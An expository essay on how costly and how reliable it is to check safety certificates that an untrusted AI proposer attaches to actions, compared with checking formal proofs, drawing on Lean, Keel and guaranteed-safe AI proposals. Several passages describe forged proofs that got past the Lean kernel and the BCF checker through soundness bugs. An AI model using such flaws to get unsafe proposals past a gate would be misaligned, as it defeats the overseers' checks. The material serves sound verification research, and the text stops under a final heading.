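# What it costs to check a safety certificate for an action, compared with a mathematical proof

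## The two kinds of checking and how to compare them

People, and increasingly AI systems, use programs called proof assistants to write mathematical proofs in a formal language that a computer can check step by step. Finding a proof may take years, but checking a finished one is usually routine because the program only has to confirm that each line follows from earlier lines by a permitted rule.

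Several proposals for safe AI apply this arrangement to actions. An AI system that nobody fully trusts proposes an action and attaches a certificate, meaning data that let another program confirm a claim without repeating the search behind it. A small trusted program, the checker, reads the certificate, and the action goes ahead only if the certificate passes. The claim is usually that the probability of harm stays below some limit in a mathematical model of the world. Checking such a claim may take more work than checking a proof, and may establish less.

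### Where the design comes from

Amin (2026), in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, traces this division of labour to LCF, a theorem prover that Robin Milner described in 1972. In LCF a theorem is a value of a protected data type, and only the few functions that carry out the rules of inference can create one. Users can write search programs of any length. A bug in a search program may stop it from finding a proof, but it cannot produce a false theorem as long as those few functions are correct. These functions form the kernel, which can be very small. In *Towards self-verification of HOL Light*, John Harrison put the kernel of HOL Light, the LCF-style prover he wrote, at about 400 lines of code.

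Under the stricter de Bruijn criterion, named after the Dutch mathematician N. G. de Bruijn, a proof assistant should produce a complete proof that a small independent program can check. Lean and Rocq, two widely used assistants, build an object that records the whole argument and is therefore a full certificate. An LCF-style prover need not keep such a record. *MirrorShard* (2013), a paper on automated proof, points out that a proof language with few features keeps the checker small but tends to make the proofs large.

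George Necula applied the idea to software in 1997 with proof-carrying code. A supplier ships a program with a proof that it obeys the recipient's safety rules, such as never reading memory outside its own area. The recipient checks the proof before running the program and doesn't have to trust the supplier.

From there it is a short step to actions in general, and Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, took it with what they call a suggester-verifier architecture. Their agent has a fallback action f(o) for every observation o, which may be as tame as doing nothing. An intelligent but not fully trusted component, the suggester, may put forward another action a, together with a formal proof that

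EU(o, a) ≥ EU(o, f(o)),

where EU stands for expected utility, the average value of the outcomes weighted by their probabilities. If the proof is valid, the agent takes action a. If the proof is faulty or missing, the agent falls back on f(o).

Expected utility (EU) is a probabilistic quantity, but this agent never calculates it. The agent needs only a definition of EU in the language of set theory, and it checks an ordinary proof. So probability alone does not stop a kernel from checking a claim. The difficulty, if there is any, is how long the proof has to be, and Fallenstein and Soares put no limit on that. They were studying a different problem, which was how an agent can justify trusting a successor that reasons as it does.

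Amin calls the two parts the proposer and the gate. The proposer may be a person, a language model or a search procedure, and the gate is a program that accepts a proposal only if it comes with the right evidence. In one of her examples, the proposals are changes to a running programming language, and each must come with a proof that existing programs keep their meaning. The gate accepts a change that makes "2 3 4", which previously had no meaning, evaluate to 24, and rejects one that would double every numerical result. Language models already work as proposers in mathematics. *From Chatbot to Proof Agent* (Stoskopf, 2026) describes a loop in which the model offers a proof step, the proof assistant checks it, and the model receives either a new goal or an error.

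### A robot and a forbidden zone

For example, a delivery robot might operate in a warehouse where one area is off limits because people work there. From the loading bay, the robot can take a short route over a wet floor or a long route around it. On the short route, it reaches the drop-off point with probability 0.90, loses its grip and rolls back to the bay with probability 0.08, and slides into the off-limits area with probability 0.02. On the long route, the same three probabilities are 0.95, 0.049 and 0.001.

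These figures form a world model, a mathematical description of how actions change the world, including any randomness in their effects. This model is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states (bay, drop-off, zone), a set of actions (the two routes) and a probability for each next state given the current state and action. A specification states precisely which outcomes are acceptable. Here it might be that the robot's probability of ever entering the zone is at most some limit p. The probability of ever entering a given set of states is called a reachability probability.

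Suppose the robot takes the short route again and again until it either delivers or slides into the zone. Its risk x satisfies

x = 0.02 + 0.08x,

because a robot that rolls back to the bay faces the same risk afresh. The solution is x = 1/46, or about 2.17%. A limit of 2% therefore rules this plan out, even though a single crossing carries a risk of exactly 2%. Now suppose the robot switches to the long route after one failed crossing. The risk from the long route, repeated as often as necessary, is 1/951, and the total comes to 0.02 + 0.08/951, about 2.01%. Under a limit of 2.1%, then, the same first crossing is acceptable or unacceptable depending on what the robot does later. A claim about one action is really a claim about that action and whatever may follow it, so the certificate has to cover either a stated plan or every plan open to the robot.

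With three states, all this is easy. Anyone given the number 1/46 can check it by substituting it into the equation, which is less work than solving the equation. A certificate is meant to save work in much the same way.

The mathematician claims that a theorem follows from certain axioms. The safety engineer claims that, under a given model, an action leads to harm with probability at most p. Both claims are conditional. The kernel does not check whether the axioms are true, and the gate does not check whether the wet floor really sends the robot astray twice in a hundred crossings. The proposer must not be able to alter the axioms or the model.

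Safety certificates and proofs are less alike in what has to be checked. A proof is a finite list of steps, and a checker can usually verify each one by looking at a few earlier ones. A probability bound sums over all the ways the future might go. The form of the claim doesn't guarantee that a short list of local checks will cover them all, and one overlooked possibility may be enough to make the bound false.

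### What the optimists claim

In *Provably Safe Systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) make the boldest case, arguing that no system, however intelligent, can prove a falsehood and that proofs are "cheap to check". They want drones, DNA synthesisers and AI chips to operate only with a valid proof of safety. As evidence that checking is easy, they cite Metamath, a proof system whose verifier is only 300 lines of Python. The verifier can handle any proof in ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, and it runs in linear time, so a proof twice as long takes about twice as long to check. Recognising a proof is trivial, but finding one is a hard search, and a natural job for AI, because the number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with the length allowed.

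Linear time here means linear in the length of the proof. Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that a safe system must have a proof of its safety, since Gödel's completeness theorem guarantees a proof for any statement that is true in all models of the axioms. But the theorem sets no useful limit on the proof's length. They also list formal verification for probabilistic programs as an unsolved problem, including proofs that undesirable outcomes have probabilities below specified limits. The gate for the robot needs proofs of this kind, so the 300 lines are good evidence about checking theorems but, as of 2023, little evidence about checking limits on risk.

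The following year, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, including Tegmark and Omohundro, turned the idea into a general framework in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). They define a guaranteed safe AI system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee that rests on a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. Their world model is more general than the robot's table because it returns a set of probability distributions for each state and action, where an MDP gives just one. An engineer who does not know the chance of a slide can then write "between 0.01 and 0.03" instead of 0.02, and the verifier must check that the specification holds across the whole range. The specification assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of a policy (a rule for choosing actions) and a world model, and the verifier "computes or estimates" that number.

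The word "estimates" matters, because the framework does not insist on proof. It accepts a proof certificate, a probabilistic bound, an asymptotic guarantee (one that becomes correct only as computing time grows without end) or some comparable assurance. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0, no quantitative guarantee, to level 10. Ad hoc testing sits at level 1, and levels 6 and 7 hold methods that would cover every case if they ran forever. They consider a guarantee strong only from level 8 up:

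| Level | What the verifier delivers |
|---|---|
| 8 | After a finite run, a bound on how much it has left uncovered |
| 9 | A sound bound: the true probability of failure is never above the stated one |
| 10 | A sound bound with a proof short enough for people to read and check |

Dalrymple and colleagues think level 9 is enough for formal proofs, since a few hundred lines of human-written code can check the proof and people need to understand only that code. They cite Norman Megill, the creator of Metamath, so their figure and Tegmark and Omohundro's come from the same proof system. The comparison with a kernel applies at level 9. A level 8 method may be well worth having, but it produces a measure of its own coverage, not a proof.

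The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk research with public money, then set up a programme on these lines. In the programme's original thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple (2024) planned a "gatekeeper" that would hold an AI agent to a specification, such as an upper limit on the probability of seriously unsafe consequences. He wanted black-box AI to do the hard work of finding proofs, but admitted that nobody knew whether this was feasible. He also allowed for a second route, in which the "certificate" is only the record of a randomised calculation. Checking that kind of certificate means confirming that the record is valid and that its random numbers match a verifiable public source.

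ARIA has since dropped the strand of the programme that was to train specialised AI for the work. Its *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that general frontier models were improving so fast that the agency expected them to acquire many of the necessary skills anyway. In version 2.0 of the thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann writes that £18 million moved from that strand to modelling and verification tools, and that the programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity, because timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

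Optimism about checking remained after the change. Ammann emphasizes neural certificates, which are functions that a neural network learns and that imply the desired property if they meet certain conditions. They developed from hand-made Lyapunov functions. A Lyapunov function is an energy-like quantity that decreases as a system moves, which shows that the system settles down. Ammann writes that the validity of such a certificate "can be checked far more cheaply than it can be found".

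This is a weaker statement than Tegmark and Omohundro's because it compares the effort of learning a certificate with the effort of checking it, without specifying how large either is. If learning a certificate takes a month and checking it takes an hour, Ammann is right, but the robot still cannot wait an hour at the loading bay. Better AI does not automatically help, because it reduces the effort of finding a certificate and leaves checking as a larger share of the total.

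### Time, exactness and trust

How far a safety certificate resembles a proof depends on how checking time grows, whether the answer is exact, and what must be trusted. Checking time needs more explanation than the other two, because calling a check "fast" means nothing without saying what its time is measured against.

A kernel compares symbols and returns yes or no. A checker can be just as exact about the robot if it uses whole numbers and fractions, such as 1/46. If it uses rounded decimals and the limit is close to the true value, rounding may change the result. If it uses random samples, its answer holds only with some stated confidence. An exact check can still confirm a loose bound, for example that the risk is at most 5% when it is really 2.17%. Such a bound is true, and its only fault is that it may block a harmless action.

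The trusted base is everything that must be correct for an accepted certificate to mean that its claim is true. For HOL Light, it includes those 400 lines and the compiler and processor used to run them. A safety bound adds the world model and the specification, and Ammann expects trust to concentrate there as AI takes over the proving. It may also add less obvious things, such as a numerical solver, a source of random numbers, or the program that translates the model into the conditions the checker sees. A checker is sound if it never accepts a false claim, and a few hundred correct lines don't guarantee that if they rely on the output of a large solver that nobody has verified.

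To compare times, suppose the warehouse has 100 positions for the robot and 20 doors, each open or shut. A compact description of how the doors and the robot behave could be a page of code. The explicit model lists every state and transition, and 100 positions with 2²⁰ arrangements of the doors make about 105 million states. With 50 doors, the code grows by perhaps thirty lines, while the number of states rises to about 10¹⁷.

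Suppose the certificate gives one number for each state, as 1/46 did for the loading bay. If each state has only a few possible successors, a checker can work through the list in time proportional to its length. Checking is then as fast as in Metamath, relative to the size of the certificate or the explicit model. But the time grows exponentially with the size of the code, since every new door doubles the work. The proposer might instead send a one-line formula that gives the number for any state. The checker then has to establish that the formula meets its condition at all 10¹⁷ states, preferably without visiting them, so the length of the certificate is no longer a good guide to how long the check will take.

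It is natural to measure the time it takes to check an ordinary proof against the proof's length, which is why "linear time" sounds like a complete answer. A gate's checking time is more often measured against the compact description, because engineers write that description, and its length barely changes when someone adds a door.

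## How a kernel checks a proof in time close to its length

A formal proof is a list of numbered lines. Each line holds a formula, the name of a rule and the numbers of the earlier lines that the rule uses. Proving C from the assumptions A, "if A then B" and "if B then C" takes five lines. The first three state the assumptions, the fourth gets B from lines 1 and 2, and the fifth gets C from lines 3 and 4. To check line 5, a program fetches lines 3 and 4 and confirms that line 3 has the form "if X then Y", that line 4 is X, and that line 5 is Y. The program doesn't have to search for useful lines, because the proof names them. The work for each line depends on the size of a few formulas and hardly at all on the proof's length, so the total work grows roughly in proportion to that length.

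Cook and Reckhow (1979), in *The Relative Efficiency of Propositional Proof Systems*, made easy checking part of the definition of a proof. They studied tautologies, which are formulas built from words like "and", "or" and "not" that are true whatever their variables stand for. They defined a proof system as a function F from strings onto the set of tautologies that a computer can calculate in polynomial time, meaning the time is at most some fixed power of the string's length. If F(w) = A, then w is a proof of A. Since F maps onto the tautologies, every tautology has a proof and nothing else does.

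It is often handier to write the function as a relation between a statement and its proof. In *Proof Complexity Notes*, a proof system for a set of statements L is a polynomial-time program V such that

x ∈ L if and only if V(x, y) accepts for some string y.

Here y is the certificate and V is the checker. The definition matches that of NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, except that it doesn't limit the length of y, so an enormous proof can still count as easy to check. Krajíček (2019) recounts in *The Cook-Reckhow definition* how the central question of the field became whether some proof system gives every tautology a proof of polynomial length. In 1979 the best upper limit on proof length that Cook and Reckhow could state for any system was exponential.

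Polynomial time is a looser standard than linear time, but part of the gap depends on how much detail the proof includes. Suppose a checker needs n² operations for a proof of length n. The prover can add the intermediate results of the check to the proof as extra lines, and a second checker can then check the longer proof in time roughly proportional to its length.

### A certificate with 33 steps

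Linux lets users load small programs, written in a format called eBPF, into the core of the operating system (also called a kernel, but unrelated to the kernel of a proof assistant). Before running such a program, Linux analyses it to check that it cannot access memory outside its own area. The analysis is crude and rejects some safe programs. A framework called BCF adds proof-carrying code, which lets an untrusted solver supply a proof that the program is safe when the analysis fails. In *Keel*, Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte (2026) built a new checker for these proofs and worked through an example.

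The program in the example has an 800-byte buffer. It writes a first record and gets back the record's size, s. It then writes a second record of at most 800 − s bytes straight after the first, so the second record can't go past byte 800. But Linux's analysis keeps a separate range for each quantity. It puts both the start and the length of the second record between 0 and 800, so it calculates that the record could end as late as byte 1,600. Linux rejects the program because the analysis doesn't track how the second record's maximum length shrinks as its start moves later.

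For the program to be accepted, the solver has to show that an overrun is impossible. Let o be the starting position as the machine computes it, after converting s from 32 bits to 64 and back, and let t = o + (800 − s) be the end of the second record. Let φ be the claim that an overrun occurs, which means that s lies between 0 and 800 and t is greater than 800. The certificate assumes φ and derives a contradiction in 33 steps totaling 852 bytes.

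| Step | Earlier steps used | Conclusion | What the checker does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 800 < 800 is false | Evaluates the constants |
| 1 | none | s + (800 + −s) = 800 | Cancels s and −s |
| 2 | none | 800 − s = 800 + −s | Rewrites subtraction as addition |
| 3–22 | one another | o = s | Strips away the conversions, one at a time |
| 23 | 22, 2 | t = s + (800 + −s) | Replaces equals by equals in t |
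| 24 | 23, 1 | t = 800 | Joins two equations |
| 25–27 | 24, 0 | 800 < t is false | Replaces t by 800 |
| 28–29 | 27 | t > 800 is false | Turns the comparison round |
| 30 | none | φ | Records the assumption |
| 31 | 30 | t > 800 | Takes one half of φ |
| 32 | 31, 29 | contradiction | Sets the two results against each other |

At step 24 the checker looks up conclusions 23 and 1, confirms that the right side of one is the left side of the other, and records t = 800. Finding a step is harder than checking it. Keel has 50 rules, and by step 32 there are 32 earlier conclusions, so someone searching for a last step with two premises would face up to 50 × 32 × 32 = 51,200 combinations, of which the certificate specifies one.

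For 42 of the 50 rules, Keel only inspects the shapes of the inputs and assembles the conclusion from their pieces. The other eight involve some calculation, such as evaluating a constant, putting a sum into standard form, or applying an entry from a table of 164 algebraic identities. These rules make the checker bigger and the proofs shorter. Short proofs matter here. Cai and colleagues mention ExoBPF, an earlier attempt at proof-carrying code for eBPF, whose developers gave it up after the proofs turned out to be very large.

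An induction justifies the final answer. Step 30 is φ itself, and each rule produces only conclusions that follow from φ. If a contradiction follows from φ, then no value of s makes φ true, and the overrun can't happen. Cai and colleagues proved this in Lean, rule by rule.

### How Keel limits its own time

A certificate can be slow to check even if each of its steps is quick. Suppose it defines x₁ as x₀ + x₀, x₂ as x₁ + x₁, and so on. After thirty definitions, x₃₀ stands for an expression with about a billion copies of x₀, and a checker that visited every copy would hang. Anyone who could submit certificates could freeze the machine with a few hundred bytes.

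Keel avoids the worst of this by storing each expression only once. Two expressions are then equal exactly when they have the same position in storage, so the checker compares two integers instead of two trees. That alone doesn't prove a bound, so Keel also has a counter for time and another for memory. It sets both at the start, in proportion to B, the combined size in bytes of the certificate and the formula φ. Before a loop that will run k times, Keel subtracts k from the time counter. Adding an expression with m parts uses 1 + m units, and every extra probe of the lookup table uses at least 1. If a counter has too few units left for the next step, Keel rejects the certificate.

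The proof of the time bound is then short in outline. Let W₀ be the starting value of the time counter and W its value at the end. Let R be the largest number of basic operations that one unit of the counter can pay for. Code between charges contains no loop whose length depends on the input, apart from short loops over the parts of one expression, so a constant A covers it. The total time T therefore satisfies

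T ≤ R(W₀ − W) + A ≤ R·W₀ + A,

because the counter never drops below zero. W₀ is proportional to B, up to a constant, so T is at most linear in B. The same argument works for memory. Nothing in it depends on how well the lookup table performs, since a badly performing table only uses up the counter sooner.

This theorem guarantees only that Keel stops in linear time, so Keel could reject a valid certificate that needs longer. Such a rejection would keep out a safe program but would not let in an unsafe one. None of the 1,891 certificates in Cai and colleagues' collection ran out of budget. Inside Linux, 98.6% of the checks took 12 to 13 millionths of a second. The remaining certificates were larger, with a median size of 5.4 KB, and took a median of 55 millionths. The counters took up only about 2% of the checking time on the ten largest certificates, and any gate with a time limit could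 use the same device.

### Timing whole libraries

Keel checks proofs in a small logic of true-or-false values and fixed-width numbers. Lean's kernel has to check proofs from nearly all of mathematics, and it has no theorem guaranteeing that checking takes linear time. In Lean, a proof is one large expression, and the kernel works out what the expression proves and compares the result with the statement of the theorem. To compare them, the kernel may have to unfold definitions and calculate, which takes a very long time for some short proofs. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2026) describes the worst case as "galactically large". How checking time grows for ordinary proofs therefore has to be measured.

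The Lean Kernel Arena, which Joachim Breitner (2026) opened for discussion in January, runs many checkers on the same exported proofs. For its figures from late November 2026, the Arena calculates running times by counting the instructions each checker executes and assuming six billion instructions per second. This makes results from different machines comparable but hides any gain from running on several processor cores.

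The largest test is Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. Its export is 5.9 GB and 112 million lines long, according to Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "mathlib"*. The official checker takes 33.7 minutes to check it, and the fastest checker, nano-lean, takes 63 seconds. The table compares Mathlib with five smaller exports. The last column is approximate because it uses the Arena's rounded figures for how much faster nano-lean is.

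| Export | Size (MB) | Official checker (s) | Official (s per MB) | nano-lean (s per MB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| init | 332 | 67 | 0.20 | 0.012 |
| std | 557 | 111 | 0.20 | 0.011 |
| cedar | 863 | 147 | 0.17 | 0.011 |
| navier-stokes-euler | 1,500 | 672 | 0.45 | 0.011 |
| cslib | 2,300 | 566 | 0.25 | 0.010 |
| mathlib | 5,900 | 2,022 | 0.34 | 0.011 |

Mathlib is about 18 times the size of init, and the official checker takes about 30 times as long to check it. Most of the checker's rates fall between 0.2 and 0.45 seconds per megabyte, with cedar slightly below, so its time is close to linear in size but not exactly. Nano-lean's rate hardly changes. Since both programs read the same proofs, much of the official checker's unevenness probably comes from how it is written rather than from the mathematics.

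An average over a library can hide a few slow proofs among many quick ones. The official checker takes 1.3 seconds per megabyte on a small test called reachability, and nano-lean is also about ten times slower on it than on the big libraries. The libraries are also biased toward quick proofs, because the people who wrote or maintained them had to wait for the kernel each time. Carneiro designed his checker for "Lean projects in the wild, not adversarial inputs", but an untrusted proposer may send either.

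### Exact answers and faulty checkers

When a correct kernel accepts a proof, the theorem certainly follows from the axioms. A proof that Lean's kernel rejects may still be valid, because the kernel's test for whether two expressions are equal by definition is incomplete. The Arena includes 30 corner cases with no expected answer. Accepting a false claim is a more dangerous mistake than rejecting a valid proof, and small checkers have made it.

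BCF's original checker is about 5,000 lines of C, and the whole scheme depends on it because the solver isn't trusted. Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs in it while writing Keel. For some kinds of step, the checker read the premises and then accepted whatever conclusion the certificate gave. Some of its rules hold for ordinary integers but fail for a computer's fixed-width numbers, which wrap around when they get too large. The other bugs were missing checks and memory errors. Cai and colleagues forged certificates that could get an unsafe program past the original checker, and confirmed that Keel rejects them.

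The unchecked steps made up 7.2% of all steps in the certificates for 361 real program files, and they included one of the 33 steps in the buffer example. They caused no trouble because the solver wrote valid steps, so years of ordinary use might never have revealed the gap.

Something similar happened with Lean's kernel. According to Carneiro, nobody reported a soundness bug in the Lean 3 kernel during its entire release history. Lean 4's developers added features to make the kernel faster, which introduced some bugs. People found several in the summer of 2026, partly because they had started using AI to look for them. Lean's release notes of 22 July 2026 credit Patrick Hulin with finding one, with help from the model GPT-5.6 Sol. To exploit that bug, an attacker had to run a program in the same process as the kernel, and anyone who could do that already had more direct ways to cheat.

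A more serious bug followed six days later. Ramana Kumar had discovered that the kernel skipped a check on certain nested data types, so it could accept a forged proof of any statement, including a false one. According to Lean's release notes of 28 July 2026, the forgery worked even under comparator, the tool the developers recommend for checking possibly dishonest proofs.

In August the developers fixed three more problems, all found by Daniel Selsam of OpenAI using the company's internal models. One was in how the kernel reused earlier answers. If it had found that a equals b and that b equals c, it assumed that a equals c. This is harmless for true equality, but the kernel's test is incomplete, so its answer about a and c could depend on which comparisons it had already made. A specially built input could exploit this inconsistency to prove a falsehood. Another problem allowed an input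 to overflow an internal counter and corrupt the kernel's data on a machine with at least 18 GB of free memory. According to its release notes of 21 August 2026, Lean also requires a newer version of GMP, an arithmetic library, because older versions could lead to wrong results. The trusted base of a Lean proof therefore includes a good deal of code outside the kernel.

According to Lean's release notes of 14 September 2026, Selsam's bugs all need deliberately constructed input and matter for proofs from an untrusted source. They are less of a concern for a mathematician checking her own work than for a gate, which gets every certificate from an untrusted source.

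### Independent kernels and verified checkers

Carneiro lists three defences: testing, independent reimplementation and formal verification. He doesn't expect testing to help much against soundness bugs, because they tend to be in places where the developer never thought anything could go wrong.

Reimplementation means that other people write a second kernel for the same logic, preferably in another language, so that a forged proof has to pass both. Disagreements between kernels expose bugs, according to slides from Lean (2026), which list kernels in C++, Rust and Lean. The Arena has 36 entries, including one in COBOL, though some are variants of one another. It gives each checker 97 invalid proofs and ranks checkers first by how few they accept. A fast checker can still accept invalid proofs. For example, rpylean finishes Mathlib in 96 seconds but accepts four of the 97.

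Independent kernels have a mixed record against the forgeries of 2026. The Rust kernel nanoda caught both forged proofs that an OpenAI agent built from the bug in stored answers. It missed another of Selsam's forgeries because it had the same flaw as the official kernel. Kumar's case is more worrying. Nanoda did not have the official kernel's bug with nested types, but it had an unrelated bug, and Kumar wrote a proof that exploited both. The *postmortem for lean kernel soundness bug 14576* reports that the forgery passed a version of nanoda that was only a week old. Two programmers are unlikely to make the same mistake, but an attacker who knows both kernels can look for a different bug in each.

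A second kernel is still worth having, particularly as it need not add much time. By the Arena's figures, running the two fastest checkers one after the other on Mathlib would take about 140 seconds, a fraction of the official checker's time.

The goal of formal verification is to prove the checker itself correct. Carneiro wrote Lean4Lean, a complete kernel for Lean, in Lean so that he could prove theorems about it. In his tests it took 58.8 minutes to check Mathlib and the libraries it depends on, compared with 44.5 for the official kernel. He has shown that its main functions are correct. For example, if the program reports that two expressions are equal by definition, then they are equal by definition in Lean's theory. These results rest on some conjectures about Lean's theory, which Carneiro thought were proved until an error turned up in the argument. They also do not cover inductive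 types, which Lean uses to define data, or the function that adds new definitions, which the kernel needs to be usable. Kumar's bug was in the handling of inductive types, so the finished part of the verification would not have ruled it out.

The attempt has still exposed a bug in the official kernel. At one point Carneiro could not prove that a routine for simplifying expressions was correct. The routine relied on a 20-bit field that recorded whether an expression contained free variables. If an expression was deep enough, the field overflowed and the program behaved as if there were none. Carneiro worked out how to use this overflow to prove a falsehood in the official kernel, and the developers changed the code. He could find the bug this way because Lean4Lean follows the official kernel closely, which also makes it less independent than a kernel written from scratch. In the Arena, Lean4Lean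 accepts none of the invalid proofs but wrongly rejects seven of the 150 valid ones, including navier-stokes-euler.

Keel shows what a finished verification involves for a much smaller logic. The program is about 6,600 lines of C. The proof that it behaves as specified takes 52,398 lines, and the proof of its time and memory bounds takes another 12,863. Cai and colleagues developed the proofs with two AI systems, Claude Code and Gemini 4 Argon, but did not rely on either to be right, because Lean checked every line. They still have to trust their definitions of computer arithmetic and of C, their descriptions of the Linux functions that Keel calls, a 268-line program that prints the C code, and the C compiler. They also depend on the part of Linux that writes down φ, because even a correct refutation gives no protection if the formula is wrong.

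Their proofs also rest on Lean's kernel, and a proof about that kernel would itself need a checker. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that Lean, if it is consistent, cannot prove its own consistency. Any proof that a Lean kernel never accepts a falsehood must therefore assume something that Lean cannot prove.

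## Mathematical proofs that are expensive to check

The certificate for the buffer program had 33 steps because the solver wrote every step down. Lean and Rocq let people leave out steps that are pure calculation, which the kernel must then do itself. This makes proofs shorter, but their length is then a poor guide to how long they take to check. Proofs that spell out every step avoid this problem, but some fill petabytes of storage.

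### Calculations left to the kernel

In Lean or Rocq, the term refl 4 proves that 4 = 4, because everything equals itself ("refl" is short for reflexivity). The same term proves that 2 + 2 = 4. A proof of one statement counts as a proof of any other statement that computes to the same thing, and 2 + 2 computes to 4. Logicians call this rule conversion, and the kernel applies it throughout a proof.

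Suppose a function F takes about 2ⁿ steps to compute at n, and someone claims that F 40 = 7. The proof, refl 7, is as short as the proof that 2 + 2 = 4, but the kernel may need about a trillion steps to check it.

A kernel can often avoid such a calculation, as Courant and Leroy (2025) explain in *A Lazy, Concurrent Convertibility Checker*. To compare F 20 with F (19 + 1), it only has to calculate 19 + 1. When both sides apply the same function, a kernel can therefore compare the arguments first and expand the function's definition only if the arguments differ. But suppose the function K returns its first argument and ignores its second. K 0 (F 20) and K 0 (F 21) are both 0, yet a kernel that compares arguments first will calculate F 20 and F 21, which differ, before it expands the definition of K.

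Small changes to a comparison can greatly change how long Rocq takes to check it. Courant and Leroy timed Rocq on exp2, a simple function that computes powers of two. Comparing exp2 15 with exp2 (14 + 1) took 30 millionths of a second. When they wrapped exp2 15 and exp2 16 in a function that always returns zero, the comparison took 0.14 seconds, almost 5,000 times as long. The order of a pair's components can matter even more. Rocq took 4 millionths of a second to determine that (exp2 15, false) differs from (exp2 16, true), because it compares the last components first. With the components swapped, it took 0.61 seconds.

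Courant and Leroy's checker tries several routes side by side and stops when one of them settles the question. It avoids the two slow cases, but it took 200 times as long as Rocq on the first comparison because running every route takes time. Its running time is at most exponential in the length of the shortest argument that settles the question. This guarantee is weak, but a checker that follows one route at a time has none of this kind.

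### The worst case

Richard Statman proved in 1979 that better strategies can't remove the worst case for simply typed lambda terms, which are expressions made only of functions and their arguments, with types that rule out endless loops. Every such expression has a final value, so a program can always check whether two of them are equal by calculating both values. But no program, whatever its method, can always do the check in "elementary" time, which is a limit of the form 2 to the power 2 to the power 2, and so on, with a fixed number of exponents and a polynomial in the input's length at the top.

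In *Simply typed convertibility is TOWER-complete even for safe lambda-terms*, Nguyễn (2023) sharpens the result. The problem is among the hardest in a class called TOWER, where the stack of exponents can get taller as the input grows. A stack of four 2s equals 65,536, and a stack of five has 19,729 digits.

This growth comes from copying. A function may use its argument twice, so applying it duplicates the argument, which may contain further functions that do the same. Nguyễn describes a method that applies all the functions it can in one round. A single round can turn an expression of size n into one of size 2ⁿ, so each round can add another exponent. The number of rounds depends on how deeply the function types are nested.

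Lean's language contains all these expressions and much more. *Encoding Lean's Type Theory in Dedukti* (Blanqui and Vaishnav, 2026) notes that equality by definition in Lean's full theory is undecidable, so every checker that always stops must be incomplete, as Lean's kernel is. In one group of the Arena's corner cases, the official checker accepts that a equals b and that b equals c but rejects that a equals c.

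Cook and Reckhow require that a proof be checkable in polynomial time, and by that standard Lean's terms don't count as proofs on their own. To meet it, a proof of F 40 = 7 would have to include the steps of the calculation, which would make it about a trillion lines long. If the proof leaves the steps out, the checker has to do them all itself.

### Small files that take seconds

Some of the Lean Kernel Arena's tests measure how well checkers handle calculations. The table gives times for the official checker and two others, nano-lean and kefir. The last two columns are again approximate.

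| Test | Size | Official | nano-lean | kefir |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| proj-applied-struct | 110.6 KB | 14.0 s | 0.001 s | 0.004 s |
| proj-applied-struct-bad (invalid) | 107.6 KB | 4.88 s | 0.87 s | 1.0 s |
| unfold-before-literal | 65.5 KB | 14.5 s | 2.6 s | 0.003 s |
| gf3-matrix-product | 781.8 KB | 1.82 s | 0.83 s | 0.76 s |
| magma-list-deep-n21 | 1.2 MB | 2.70 s | 0.05 s | 0.07 s |
| magma-list-deep-n36 | 1.2 MB | 35.5 s | 0.43 s | 0.41 s |

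On proj-applied-struct, the official checker takes about 127 seconds per megabyte, about 370 times as long as it takes on Mathlib. Nano-lean is more than 11,000 times faster, and checks it about as fast per megabyte as it checks the big libraries. So the official checker is doing work it could have skipped, and the proof itself isn't hard to check. But nano-lean is slow on some proofs too. It takes 2.6 seconds to check unfold-before-literal, which kefir checks in about 3 milliseconds.

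The files in the last two rows are both 1.2 MB, but the official checker takes 13 times as long on the second as on the first. The two faster checkers also take six to nine times as long, so one checker's bad strategy can't explain the difference. The official checker's memory use rises from 0.7 GB to 7.8 GB.

The invalid test matters most for a gate. Nano-lean takes about 700 times as long to reject it as to accept the valid version, probably because a shortcut for showing that two expressions are equal doesn't help when they differ. A gate therefore needs a time limit for each certificate, like Keel's.

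Two smaller tests reproduce Courant and Leroy's examples, using a function called count that takes about n² steps on input n. They show that a checker's speed depends on whether its order of work suits the proof. In Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "perf/discarded-argument"*, another function ignores the result of count, so it is faster to expand that function first. The official checker takes 169 milliseconds and a checker called mini takes 37. In Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "perf/args-before-unfold"*, it is faster to compare the arguments first. The official checker takes 40 milliseconds, and mini reaches the 40-second limit.

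Sometimes there is no quick way to check a proof. Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "perf/church-numerals"* compares 120 × 121 with 121 × 120, writing each number n as a function that applies another function n times. The file is 9.6 KB, but reaching the final form takes 14,520 steps, and no two steps share any work.

### Proof by reflection

Proof by reflection deliberately uses the kernel's ability to calculate. People write a program that answers some type of question, prove once that its "yes" is always correct, and then have the kernel run it. *LEAN-SMT* (Mohamed, Mascarenhas and colleagues, 2025) does this for equations between polynomials. Proving the program correct took about 70 theorems and 620 lines of Lean. The kernel can then check a long equation by running the program on both sides and comparing the results, so the proof doesn't have to contain any algebra.

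The drawback is that kernels interpret programs slowly, and Lean's kernel is slower at this than Rocq's, which was designed for such work. When Mohamed and colleagues compiled their program into machine code, it ran up to 25 times faster on very large expressions. They also tested two tools on proofs from an automated solver. Their own tool, which relies only on Lean's kernel, verified 71% of the proofs, while Ethos, an ordinary C++ program, verified 98%. Speed may not explain the whole gap, because their tool supports only about 200 of the solver's more than 662 rules.

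Lean's native_decide command makes some proofs faster to check by compiling and running a program instead of having the kernel do the calculation. It adds an axiom that the program's answer was "true", so the proof depends on Lean's compiler and runtime, the C compiler and an arithmetic library, as well as on the kernel. Mathlib doesn't accept proofs that use native_decide.

### Proofs that fill petabytes

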